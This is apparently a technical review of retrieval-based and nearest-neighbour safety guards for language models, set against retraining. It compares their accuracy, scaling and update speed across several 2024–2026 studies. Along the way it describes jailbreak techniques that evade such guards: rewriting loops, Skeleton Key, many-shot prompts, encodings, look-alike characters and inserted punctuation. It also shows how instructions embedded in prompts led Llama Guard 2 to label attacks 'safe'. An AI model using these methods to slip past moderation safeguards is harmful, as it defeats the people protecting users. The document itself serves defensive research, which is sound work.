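Cover and Hart's result describes the end point and not how quickly a growing library approaches it. The speed depends on how far a new prompt usually is from its nearest record. If *n* records are spread evenly through a space with *d* dimensions, the expected number within a small distance *r* of a prompt is about *c n r^d*, where *c* is a constant. The nearest record tends to lie where that number reaches 1, so

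r ≈ (1 / (c n))^(1/d).

Halving *r* therefore takes about 2^*d* times as many records.

| Effective dimensions | Records needed to halve the distance | Reduction in distance from doubling the records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 29% |
| 5 | 32 times | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |
| 20 | about a million times | 3% |

The effective dimensions are the independent ways in which the prompts differ. They are usually far fewer than the numbers in the embedding, because many of those numbers rise and fall together. Even with only ten effective dimensions, an operator with 1,691 records would need about 1.7 million to halve the typical distance.

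A single family of attacks is much easier to cover. Stage-play requests for poison recipes may differ mainly in the poison, the characters and the setting, so a few dozen records could cover most of the variations. This fits GuardrailAgent's results, where detection improved quickly for attacks with a fixed template but much less for PAIR and TAP.

Methods based on class averages can become accurate with few examples, but then level off. The uncertainty in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples, regardless of the number of dimensions. This helps explain how *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* reported accuracy on a par with fine-tuned guards from only 1,000 examples. Once the averages have settled, more examples of the same kind can add little accuracy because the boundary between the classes remains flat. A neighbour vote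 is less reliable at first, but it can keep refining its boundary as examples are added.

### Attackers don't draw their prompts at random

The theory assumes that stored and future prompts come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues' validation and test splits come close to meeting this condition, but attackers' prompts don't, because attackers look for prompts that the guard misses and keep using the ones that work.

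Suppose a guard misses 1% of the rewritten versions of an attack, and each rewrite succeeds or fails independently. Someone who tries 100 rewrites has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If a larger library halves the miss rate, the chance drops to 39%, but 200 rewrites bring it back to 63%. Halving the miss rate would look like a large improvement on a benchmark, but it would only slow down a persistent attacker who uses a language model to generate the rewrites.

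When a guard blocks one family of attacks, attackers have a reason to try something else, so the attacks in its library can become less representative of new ones. An operator can get a more realistic estimate of how accuracy changes as the library grows by building it from attacks found before a certain date and testing it on those found later.

The assumption is more reasonable for harmless prompts. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter isn't trying to avoid the stored examples, and next week's cover letter requests will probably resemble this week's. Adding a random sample of ordinary traffic should therefore reduce false positives roughly as the theory predicts, until a new product or a new group of users changes that traffic. Operators need to search more deliberately for unsafe records instead of relying on a random sample.

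### Coverage, labels and the number of neighbours

Random collection finds rare attacks inefficiently. If one family makes up one in a thousand attacks, an operator who labels 1,000 random attacks has a 37% chance of finding no example of it, and will usually find only one or two otherwise. In an equal vote among 13 neighbours, an attack otherwise surrounded by safe records is flagged only if at least seven unsafe examples are nearby. Collecting seven at random would take about 7,000 labelled attacks. Someone who recognises the family could write seven examples in a few minutes, or use a language model to generate them from one original, a technique called proliferation.

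Class-RAG's results show that coverage can matter a lot. The first 212 external records enlarged the library by only 3% but more than doubled the AUPRC on I2P++. Chen and colleagues, a different team, reported a similar result in their study of Safety Context Retrieval. In a preliminary experiment, even a minimal set of examples of one jailbreak pattern made a model much more resistant to it.

Some methods of tidying a library reduce its coverage. Class-RAG dropped clusters with fewer than two prompts, which removed nine of the 1,000 safe clusters but 300 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. As a result, up to 300 unsafe prompts that resembled no others were left out of the library. Removing isolated examples is a sensible precaution against mislabelled or meaningless records, but it can also remove new attacks, which start out as isolated examples. Having someone review those prompts would be safer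 than deleting them automatically.

The new records also helped less with some altered prompts. Adding all the new records raised AUPRC on unaltered I2P++ prompts from 0.229 to 0.791, but only from 0.183 to 0.318 on prompts with punctuation inserted inside the words. An operator who expects this disguise could store altered copies or, with less effort, remove the inserted punctuation before the search.

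Wrong labels also limit accuracy, and adding records alone doesn't remove this limit if the error rate stays the same. Suppose every prompt in a region is unsafe, but reviewers have labelled 10% of the records there as safe. A guard that copies the nearest record's label will miss 10% of the attacks in that region. An equally weighted majority vote among the three nearest records lowers this to 2.8%, and a vote among the nearest 13 lowers it to about 0.01%.

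A larger *k* therefore works better against label errors, while a smaller one works better for rare attacks. With *k* = 1, one correct record can be enough to block a new attack, but one mislabelled record can also let through an attack that was previously blocked. With *k* = 13, isolated mistakes hardly matter, but the operator may need to add several records before an update has any effect. Weighting by inverse distance reduces this trade-off for close copies of a stored attack, though it gives a mislabelled close copy the same extra influence.

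A larger vote also helps only if the mistakes are independent. A reviewer who thinks that all surgical descriptions are harmful will mislabel a whole group of similar prompts, so the 13 nearest records may all be wrong. An attacker can concentrate deliberate mistakes in the same way. Vartanian (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, found that neighbour votes are vulnerable in practice to maliciously inserted data and that reducing the number of dimensions is an effective defence. A second reviewer who checks a few records from each cluster is more likely to find such groups than one who checks the same number at random, because random checks go mostly to the largest clusters.

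## What happens when an attack does not look like the stored examples?

A larger knowledge base helps most with prompts that resemble its records. An attack can differ from those records in its subject, disguise or format. If the records are mostly requests for poison recipes, a request for help with forging prescriptions has a new subject. A request for a poison recipe has a new disguise if it is full of odd symbols or translated into Marathi, and a new format if it is placed inside a 5,000-word document.

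A similarity search helps little when an attack is about a new subject, because the nearest stored examples are about other things and their labels are a poor guide. When an attack disguises a familiar subject, the result depends on the embedding model. If the disguised request gets nearly the same embedding as the plain one, the search finds the right examples. Otherwise, it works no better than it would on a new subject. Length and layout also affect the embedding, so a request's format can cause the search to return the wrong examples even when the meaning is plain.

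### New subjects and new languages

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a training-free guard on both unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar languages. Its store held 13,811 unsafe English prompts from a public collection of prompt injections, and no safe ones. The guard's score for a prompt *x* was its highest cosine similarity to any record *c*,

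s(x) = max cos(f(x), f(c)),

where *f* is BGE-M3, an embedding model that covers many languages. The team translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with an open translation model. The table gives the share of attacks that the guard caught when it could block no more than about 1% of harmless prompts.

| Test collection | English | Translated |
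|---|---|---|
| Collection that supplied the records | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Another prompt-injection collection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (varied harmful content) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

An attack's language affected detection much less than its subject. Translation lowered the guard's detection rate by at most 13 percentage points on any collection, but the guard missed nearly every attack in Aegis 2.0 in every language. Random scoring would catch 1% of attacks under the same limit.

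Having relevant records seems to matter more than having many. On Aegis in English, this guard had an AUROC of about 0.62 with its 13,811 records. Ronchetti's neighbour vote on embeddings alone reached 0.809 on medium-length Aegis prompts with 100 records. Those 100 came from Aegis's training split and half of them were safe, so the vote had both safe and unsafe examples on the right subjects. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different embedding models and selections of prompts.

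The 91.9% may be due more to the collection than to the guard. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on language models' hidden states and tested each one on a collection left out of its training. Leaving out what appears to be the same prompt-injection collection lowered accuracy on it by only 1.2 points, compared with 25.4 points for the collection that supplied Alanova and colleagues' records.

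Fomin's results also show that trained guards have trouble with unfamiliar sources. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the training data included prompts from the same collections as the test, and 0.912 when it didn't. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. One reason is that a classifier can learn the style of each collection instead of the signs of an attack. Another of Fomin's classifiers identified a prompt's source among 18 collections with 96.6% accuracy. A classifier that uses a knowledge base can also rely on a collection's style, as Class-RAG probably did with the photo captions in I2P++. To rule this out, an operator can delete every record from one source before testing on that source.

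If the store has no safe records, adding unsafe ones to cover more subjects also makes the guard block more harmless prompts at a fixed threshold, because a prompt's highest similarity to any record can only stay the same or rise as the store grows. Alanova and colleagues measured this effect on English prompts from the collection that supplied the records. Using the whole store instead of a quarter of it raised the share of attacks caught from 94.8% to 98.1% and the share of harmless prompts blocked from 63% to 80%.

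The same trade-off probably explains the paper's largest reported benefit, an average cut of 96% in successful jailbreaks on that collection. Of 500 attacks that the open model translated into Russian, 214 succeeded against Qwen3-4B without the guard and five succeeded with it. Those five were 62.5% of the attacks that got past the guard, so it let through only eight of the 500. Because the guard separates attacks from harmless prompts only moderately well on this collection, being that strict must also make it block a great many harmless prompts. On Aegis, the average cut in successful jailbreaks was 19%.

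An embedding model's weakness in one language may not show up in another. On the first collection, BGE-M3 caught 25.6% of English attacks and multilingual-e5-large caught 24.4%. On Chinese versions from the open translation model, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% and multilingual-e5-large caught only 4.8%. An operator who compared the two only in English would have seen little difference between them.

Alanova and colleagues tested a guard they had designed themselves. No outside team appears to have published a 2026 test of Class-RAG, ADRAG, FORTRESS or GuardrailAgent on languages or attack families missing from their stored examples. Chen and colleagues used only English data for Class-RAG and warn that it may do worse in other languages.

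### Altered text

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG on prompts that a program had disguised in eight ways: changing capitals, inserting punctuation, adding text, adding stray spaces, merging words, substituting look-alike characters, introducing typing errors and splitting words. The program makes these changes without checking whether they fool the classifier, so the test is weak evidence of how Class-RAG would handle an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

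Class-RAG had an average AUPRC of 0.938 across the unaltered prompts and all eight altered versions, compared with 0.908 for the same base model fine-tuned without retrieval. On a second set of prompts, which the paper labels out-of-distribution, the averages were 0.920 and 0.915. Changing capitals or punctuation, or adding stray spaces, barely affected either classifier. The table covers the other five alterations.

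| Alteration | Familiar prompts, no retrieval | Familiar prompts, Class-RAG | Out-of-distribution, no retrieval | Out-of-distribution, Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.889 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |

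Retrieval helped with all five alterations on familiar prompts. On out-of-distribution prompts, its entire net gain came from prompts with look-alike characters, and it made the classifier worse on merged and split words. Retrieval may help because the retrieved records restate the subject in normal spelling. If "poison" reaches the classifier in fragments, four correctly spelled records about poison would make the subject clear, but the library has to contain such records.

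Whether retrieval helped also depended on the embedding model. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with WPIE, a small model that Meta had trained on content moderation data. On the out-of-distribution prompts, Class-RAG's average fell to 0.901, below the base model's 0.915 without retrieval.

Altering the text of prompts hurt Class-RAG most where it depended most on its library. Inserted punctuation made no difference on the CoPro prompts, but on I2P++, with the enlarged library, it cut AUPRC from 0.791 to 0.318. Look-alike characters cut AUPRC to 0.549 and stray spaces to 0.601, while merged words, extra text and changed capitals slightly raised it. Retrieving four examples instead of none raised AUPRC by 0.414 on unaltered I2P++ prompts, but by only 0.091 on prompts with inserted punctuation. The library was the same in both cases, so the search presumably failed to find the useful records,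 and adding more records in normal spelling would probably not have solved this.

Besides stripping out inserted punctuation, a guard can decode encoded text before classifying it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a trained classifier that works on sentence embeddings. It first decodes any text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The classifier caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts in a test of attack families outside its training data. Decoding requires a separate decoder for each encoding, so it covers only the encodings that someone has anticipated.

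Text written to fool an embedding model can defeat safeguards built on that model. Adding a check that doesn't rely on embeddings limits the damage. For example, a perplexity test may catch some scrambled text, and GuardrailAgent checks inputs against known attack strategies in addition to running a similarity search. Chang and colleagues swapped in synonyms to evade that search, but the swaps raised the share of jailbreaks that the input check as a whole caught.

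### Prompts longer than the stored examples

Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard tested the effect of prompt length, using Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it and starting from the standard bank of 100 short prompts. It sorted the test prompts into three groups of about 250 to 300 each: short (up to 256 tokens), medium (257 to 1,000) and long (over 1,000, up to 6,459). In the harmful-content test, it removed any prompt that matched a bank prompt or shared its first 200 characters with one, so that near-copies couldn't inflate the scores.

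On harmful content, the AUROC of the hidden-state score fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on long ones, averaged over the two models. With Gemma, it fell to 0.521, close to chance. The embedding score still had an AUROC of 0.785 on long prompts, which kept the combined score's AUROC at 0.721. An operator who monitored only the combined score could have missed that the hidden-state score had almost stopped working.

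Ronchetti traces the fall to drift, truncation and dilution. Drift means that the last token's hidden state changes as the prompt gets longer, because the model computes it from more tokens. kNNGuard also standardises every prompt with means and standard deviations from the short bank, which fit long prompts poorly. Ronchetti measured the drift in the factual-error test by comparing the average of the bank's well-supported answers with that of well-supported test answers. With Qwen, their cosine similarity was 0.84 for short inputs, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones.

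Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.725 on the medium inputs and 0.598 on the long ones, even though the medium inputs had drifted further by this measure. Part of the drift may also reflect subject matter, since the short bank came from one question-answering dataset and the test inputs came from several.

The embedding score is affected by truncation because the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, processes only the first 256 tokens of a prompt. This cut off the question and answer in every long factual-error input, but mattered much less for harmful content. When Ronchetti embedded the first, middle and final stretches of the long prompts separately, all three gave similar AUROCs, between 0.81 and 0.88, evidently because the harmful subject runs through the whole prompt in this collection. Truncation would remove a single harmful request near the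 end of a long, otherwise harmless report.

Dilution happens because kNNGuard represents a prompt of any length by one hidden state per layer. A short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens can then have little effect on those hidden states.

### What repaired the guard on long prompts

Ronchetti tried several training-free remedies. The table gives the AUROC on harmful-content prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models. Each of the last two rows adds a change to the row above it.

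| Set-up | Hidden-state score | Embedding score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Half short, half long records | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate short and long banks | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Encoder that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Scoring by windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

kNNGuard addresses dilution by scoring the prompt in windows. It takes the hidden states at every 256th token and at the end, scores each position against the bank of stored examples, and averages the two highest scores. The model already computes these hidden states when it processes the prompt, so it doesn't need a second run. For the embedding score, the encoder processes overlapping stretches of about 256 tokens separately.

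Suppose a prompt has ten windows, of which eight score 0.2 and two score 0.7 because they contain a harmful passage. The average of all ten is 0.30, which is below a threshold of 0.5, but the average of the top two is 0.70, so the guard blocks the prompt. If one window in a harmless prompt scores 0.7 by chance and the rest score 0.2, the top two average 0.45 and the prompt passes, whereas using only the highest score would block it.

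New data repaired part of the failure in the hidden-state score, but more than half of the total AUROC gain of 0.274 came from using the examples differently. Replacing half the bank with long prompts raised AUROC by 0.118. Keeping two banks and choosing between them by prompt length added 0.050, and scoring by windows added another 0.106.

Nearly all of the guard's overall improvement came from the new data. The embedding score reached 0.895 with the mixed bank, higher than any combined score in the table. Because the encoder never reads past the 256th token, this improvement can't come from reading more of each prompt. Long prompts in Aegis probably differ in kind from short ones, and the new records supplied examples of long ones. Using an encoder that reads whole prompts made the results worse. An operator who went by the combined score would keep two banks and skip the last two changes,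 although the margins of error for 0.886 and 0.853 overlap.

None of the remedies helped much with long factual-error inputs. The hidden-state AUROC rose from 0.556 to 0.607 with separate banks, then fell back to 0.562 with windows. The answer comes at the end of each input, so the hidden states at earlier positions can't reflect whether the answer is right. A harmful request that makes sense only when combined with a distant part of the document would probably cause the same difficulty.

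### When format is a false clue

Familiar formatting can also make a guard block harmless text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, for detecting prompt injections in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. In the usual test, a classifier given only seven numbers describing text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The injections came at predictable moments and made the text longer, so the classifier could detect them from these numbers.

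Kale and Vishwanath then built two kinds of harmless comparison for each attack. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. In applications from the training data, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data and switching to a more strongly regularised classifier reduced these figures to 17% and 11%, with most of the improvement coming from the added data.

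Adding only clean twins to the training data left 89% of look-alikes flagged, whereas adding only look-alikes cut the figure to 12%. A neighbour vote needs no training, but its bank can cause the same problem. If every stored text with a certain layout is an attack, the layout alone may be enough to block a new prompt. For each attack in a distinctive format, an operator can store a harmless text in the same format. This will help if the embedding or hidden state also reflects the difference in content.

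The new training data had a drawback in applications that the probes had never seen. At the default threshold, the new probes caught 58% of attacks without the special formatting, while the ordinary probes caught 95%. The new probes ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably (AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78), but their scores were lower overall, so fewer attacks crossed the threshold.

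### A threshold set on familiar prompts

An unfamiliar disguise can also lower an attack's score. At its default threshold of 0.25, *Reflex-Guard* caught all 60 prompts that imitated GCG but none of the 60 based on DrAttack, an attack that splits a harmful request into parts. The DrAttack prompts scored 0.05 on average, and a threshold of 0.03 caught all of them. That threshold is usable only if few harmless prompts score above it.

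A threshold can also block too many harmless prompts when they come from new sources. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a neighbour vote on hidden states with a store of about 65,000 labelled texts and images. Its thresholds were set to block fewer than 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set. On separate test data, the best version blocked 0.5% of harmless texts, at least five times the intended rate. The threshold also depends on the model that supplies the hidden states. When Azov and colleagues moved their settings to Gemma-4-E2B-it, resetting only the threshold raised F1 on text from 0.62 to 0.79.

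An operator can reset a threshold without any examples of the new attack. Kale and Vishwanath reset theirs to the score that only 1% of an application's normal tool outputs exceeded. This brings the false positive rate back to a chosen level, but it can't separate attacks from harmless prompts with the same scores. On Aegis, Alanova and colleagues' guard still missed more than nine in ten attacks when false positives were limited to about 1%.

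## Does adding examples work as well as retraining?

When a guard misses an attack, its operator can store the attack as a new record or retrain the guard on it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods on the same jailbreaks, and retraining worked much better. However, the stored-example guard was basic, and every language model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier. Much of retraining's advantage also came from using a language model to generate many more attacks from each observed one.

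### How RapidResponseBench works

RapidResponseBench, which Peng and colleagues released in November 2024, simulates the situation of a company that has found a few successful jailbreaks and wants to stop similar ones. It covers six attack strategies. The defence learns from one form of each strategy. The test then uses new prompts of that form and a variant the defence hasn't seen.

| Strategy | Known form | Unseen variant |
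|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites the prompt until it works | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or a Python script that the model has to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model to start its answer by agreeing |
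| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the user's messages in Base64 or with digits in place of letters |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Encodes it in Morse code |

The protected models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each sit behind Llama Guard 2, a later guard from Meta with eight billion weights. Peng and colleagues ran the strategies on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests: one to get examples for the defence, one for the known-form test and one for the variants. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights judged whether each attack had worked. The benchmark measures false positives on WildChat, a filtered collection of real messages to ChatGPT.

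Llama Guard 2 stopped all ordinary many-shot prompts, so Peng and colleagues strengthened the prompts by adding a note to each message saying that the message was safe and that the guard's assessment should be "safe". Because the guard is itself a language model that follows instructions, it then gave that assessment.

### Turning one attack into a thousand

All five defences in the benchmark use proliferation, in which a language model (here Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. Given a request for a poison recipe written as stage dialogue, it might write a request for help with forging prescriptions, also as stage dialogue. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Because the model might refuse, they wrote the start of its answer.

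Some attempts to generate attack examples fail. In one published example, the generator was supposed to write a Skeleton Key prompt asking for a bomb made from household items, but it produced a request for a device that warns a community of emergencies. If an operator stores that prompt as unsafe, a nearest-neighbour vote may block harmless questions about emergency planning, whereas in fine-tuning one bad example among thousands matters less.

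### Five uses for the same examples

Of the five defences, Guard Few-shot most resembles the retrieval systems described earlier. It embeds the new prompt with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, finds the five most similar observed or generated jailbreaks, and places them in Llama Guard 2's prompt as examples. The guard's weights stay the same.

Guard Fine-tuning trains Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless WildChat messages. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains a small correction to it,

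W′ = W + s · BA,

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices and *s* is a constant. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and a rank of 8, the setting used here, *B* and *A* hold 16,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in *W*. After training, Peng and colleagues reset the blocking threshold so that the system refused as often as it had before.

Embedding fits a logistic regression to embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It uses the same jailbreaks and 6,000 harmless prompts, each counting five times as much as a jailbreak.

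The last two defences need no gradient updates and store what they learn as data. For Regex, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets up to five tries per jailbreak to write a text pattern that matches the jailbreak but nothing in a fixed set of harmless prompts. The system then blocks any prompt that matches a stored pattern. For Defense Prompt, Claude writes a short reminder that stops a particular jailbreak when added after the user's message. The system stores these reminders and uses similarity to choose one for each new prompt.

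### Fine-tuning did best

With one observed example per strategy, Guard Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) on known forms and by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) on unseen variants. Peng and colleagues report that only one other defence, Regex, cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on known forms, which implies that Guard Few-shot achieved a smaller reduction.

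| Defence | Gradient updates | Known forms, one example each | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Yes | Success rate cut more than 240 times | Cut more than 15 times |
| Regex | No | Cut more than 15 times | Much less effective than on known forms |
| Embedding | Small classifier only | Smaller reduction | Much less effective than on known forms |
| Guard Few-shot | No | Smaller reduction | Lost less of its effect than Regex or Embedding |
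| Defense Prompt | No | Smaller reduction | Sometimes more effective than on known forms |

The factor of 240 is imprecise. In the same single-example setting, the average success rate across both tests was about 1.3% after fine-tuning. If known forms and variants were equally successful at first, the update reduced their success rate from about 38% to about 0.15% for known forms and 2.4% for variants. The known-form test has roughly 1,700 combinations of prompt and protected model, so 0.15% would be two or three successes. One more or one fewer would change the factor considerably.

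All five defences raised the share of harmless WildChat messages that the system refused, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. Guard Fine-tuning raised it least, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned guard could learn what ordinary WildChat messages look like, because its training included other messages from that collection. Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before.

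Embedding lost more of its effect on variants than Guard Few-shot did. This bears on whether avoiding gradient updates matters, because a refitted classifier has little value over a knowledge base if it fails when attackers change their wording. Both methods use the same encoder, so the difference probably comes from what happens after the search. Guard Few-shot gives Llama Guard 2 the text of the prompt, while Embedding gives its logistic regression only the embedding.

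### What stronger models might change

Several features of Guard Few-shot probably held it back. Llama Guard 2 was not trained to use retrieved examples, unlike the classifiers in Class-RAG and ADRAG. The description of Guard Few-shot's store mentions only jailbreaks, so the five examples given to the guard were all attacks, with no similar but harmless prompts for comparison. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, which is just the opening of a long many-shot prompt.

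Llama Guard 2 also accepts at most 8,192 tokens, and the system cuts out the middle of anything longer. Five stored many-shot prompts could reach that limit on their own. Their notes would also go into the guard's prompt, which may therefore have contained repeated instructions to answer "safe".

Newer models accept longer prompts and make better use of examples, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The ranking of the two methods may not change, though, because fine-tuning would also start from a better model. Better use of examples also doesn't help when the search returns nothing relevant. For example, a request in Morse code has little in common with stored requests in a Caesar cipher, except that both are encoded.

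Proliferation would also improve, which may favour retraining. When Peng and colleagues replaced the weakest generator (8 billion weights) with the strongest (405 billion), the attack success rate against Guard Fine-tuning fell by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady across model sizes. The other defences hardly benefited.

### Fine-tuning depended on the generated attacks

Guard Fine-tuning's average attack success rate across known forms and variants fell from 12% without proliferation to about 1.3% with 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy. The rates for Regex and Embedding fell by roughly half, and the rate for Defense Prompt barely fell.

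With no generated attacks, however, Defense Prompt did better than both Guard Fine-tuning and Regex. An operator who has one example of each attack and cannot generate more may therefore be better off storing a defense prompt than fine-tuning. In this test, Guard Fine-tuning trained on copies of one jailbreak per strategy, because Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples until the data set reached its usual size.

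Those repeats could also have hurt Guard Few-shot. If its list contained hundreds of copies of the same jailbreak, the five nearest examples could all be identical. A real knowledge base would store the jailbreak once, so the other four examples would be different.

An operator can add generated attacks to a knowledge base as easily as to a training set, but a neighbour vote also needs harmless prompts that resemble those attacks. If the operator added only a thousand unsafe records about poison in stage plays, all 13 nearest neighbours of the drama student's request might be unsafe. The operator could use the same generator to write and store harmless requests in the same style.

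### How much of the delay is training

Class-RAG's training run would have taken under half an hour if all eight processors in the machine shared the work. Chen and colleagues say that changes to the library take effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the index updates, but that estimate covers only the last step of ingestion.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a production system that updates a guard model with 1.7 billion weights at Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. An update normally takes about 16 hours.

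| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare a description with at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | 5 hours |
| The system checks the examples and selects some for training | 3 hours |
| The guard trains on eight H100 processors | 6 hours |
| Reinforcement learning corrects remaining errors, if needed | 8 hours |

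Training takes six of the 16 hours, so a knowledge base that needed the same 4,000 examples would save less than half the time. Starting with the 30 examples that staff have already prepared can save much more, because those could go live after about two hours and a test.

Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, while SESG takes 16 to 24. Ming and colleagues say that SESG needs roughly a fifth of the time, which is close to the most favourable comparison, 16 hours against 90. The slowest SESG updates take 60% as long as the fastest manual ones. From April to June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other after two failed attempts, because it was an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good training data.

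A smaller guard can learn even faster. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds its guard on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million weights, and updates it with LoRA one prompt at a time, at 0.6 seconds per update. For half of the ten attack types tested, the guard reached its best detection rate after about two updates. The slowest type took 38 updates, or about 23 seconds. Attacks with a fixed template were easiest, while requests in Base64 or Zulu took longer. Because these updates are so fast, saving computing time can't justify choosing ingestion over retraining.

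### What starts an update

Adding examples and retraining both depend on first detecting the attack that the classifier missed. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can detect harmful answers after sending them, for instance through human review. AdaptiveGuard is meant to detect new attacks automatically. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe and average unsafe training prompts, and flags the prompt as new if it is too far from both.

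In Yang and colleagues' test, this check found 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Those figures imply that it flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would get about 350 false alerts a day. In the experiment, AdaptiveGuard learned only from the flagged prompts that were jailbreaks. A running system that labelled every flagged prompt unsafe would learn to block unusual but harmless text, so someone would have to check the labels.

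The check also misses threats that look ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from Sangfor's traffic. The check never triggered an update for false claims about which country owns a territory (F1 of 18.8%) or for misinformation that could cause physical harm (F1 of 70.1%). On the other four, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues then trained AdaptiveGuard on all of the examples anyway, and its F1 was between 86% and 95%.

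SESG instead looks for groups of unfamiliar prompts. It embeds each conversation and averages the cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples. When at least 30 unfamiliar conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether it's a new kind of harm. SESG therefore uses nearest-neighbour search to help decide when to retrain. It gets new jailbreak techniques from staff, customers and published research.

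Ming and colleagues object that memory-based guards can store an attack only after someone has encountered it, and that they generalise weakly to variants. SESG also needs examples before it can respond, so any advantage would have to come from handling variants better. Their experiments include no guard that retrieves stored attacks, so they don't test this claim.

### Does retraining make a guard forget?

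Training a model on new material can make it lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A knowledge base keeps every record until someone deletes it, but a new safe record can still outweigh an older unsafe record nearby.

SESG avoids most forgetting by retraining from the base model each time on all the data it has kept. The table gives F1 on test sets from Sangfor's traffic for the six threats Ming and colleagues tracked, in the order SESG learned them.

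| Threat | Original guard | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

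Performance on each threat fell by at most 0.6 points between the update that added it and the final update. Changes in F1 on six public benchmarks ranged from a drop of 0.2 points to a rise of 3.0. The original guard was trained on about 200,000 examples and each new threat adds only 2,000 to 2,800, so retraining on everything needn't get much slower for a long time. However, the operator has to keep the old data.

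*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model, DARWIN-Guard, against an automated attacker. The guard started as Qwen3Guard and went through 20 rounds of training with 500 examples each, with each round continuing from the previous version. In every round, the attacker disguised prompts to fool the current guard, and the guard trained on both the disguised prompts and the originals.

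Later versions of DARWIN-Guard resisted earlier versions of the attacker better than earlier guards did. However, the attacker's set of strategies grew from 50 to 200 as it added new ones and kept the old, so later training rounds could include old attacks too. This is good evidence that continued training on old attacks preserves resistance to them, but it doesn't show how much resistance a guard would keep without that training.

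The evidence from AdaptiveGuard is weaker. Yang and colleagues updated one guard on ten attack types in turn and tested it on each type right after it had trained on that type. The guard detected 100% of held-out prompts, which they take as a sign that it retained what it had learned. To measure forgetting, they would have had to test the earlier types again at the end.

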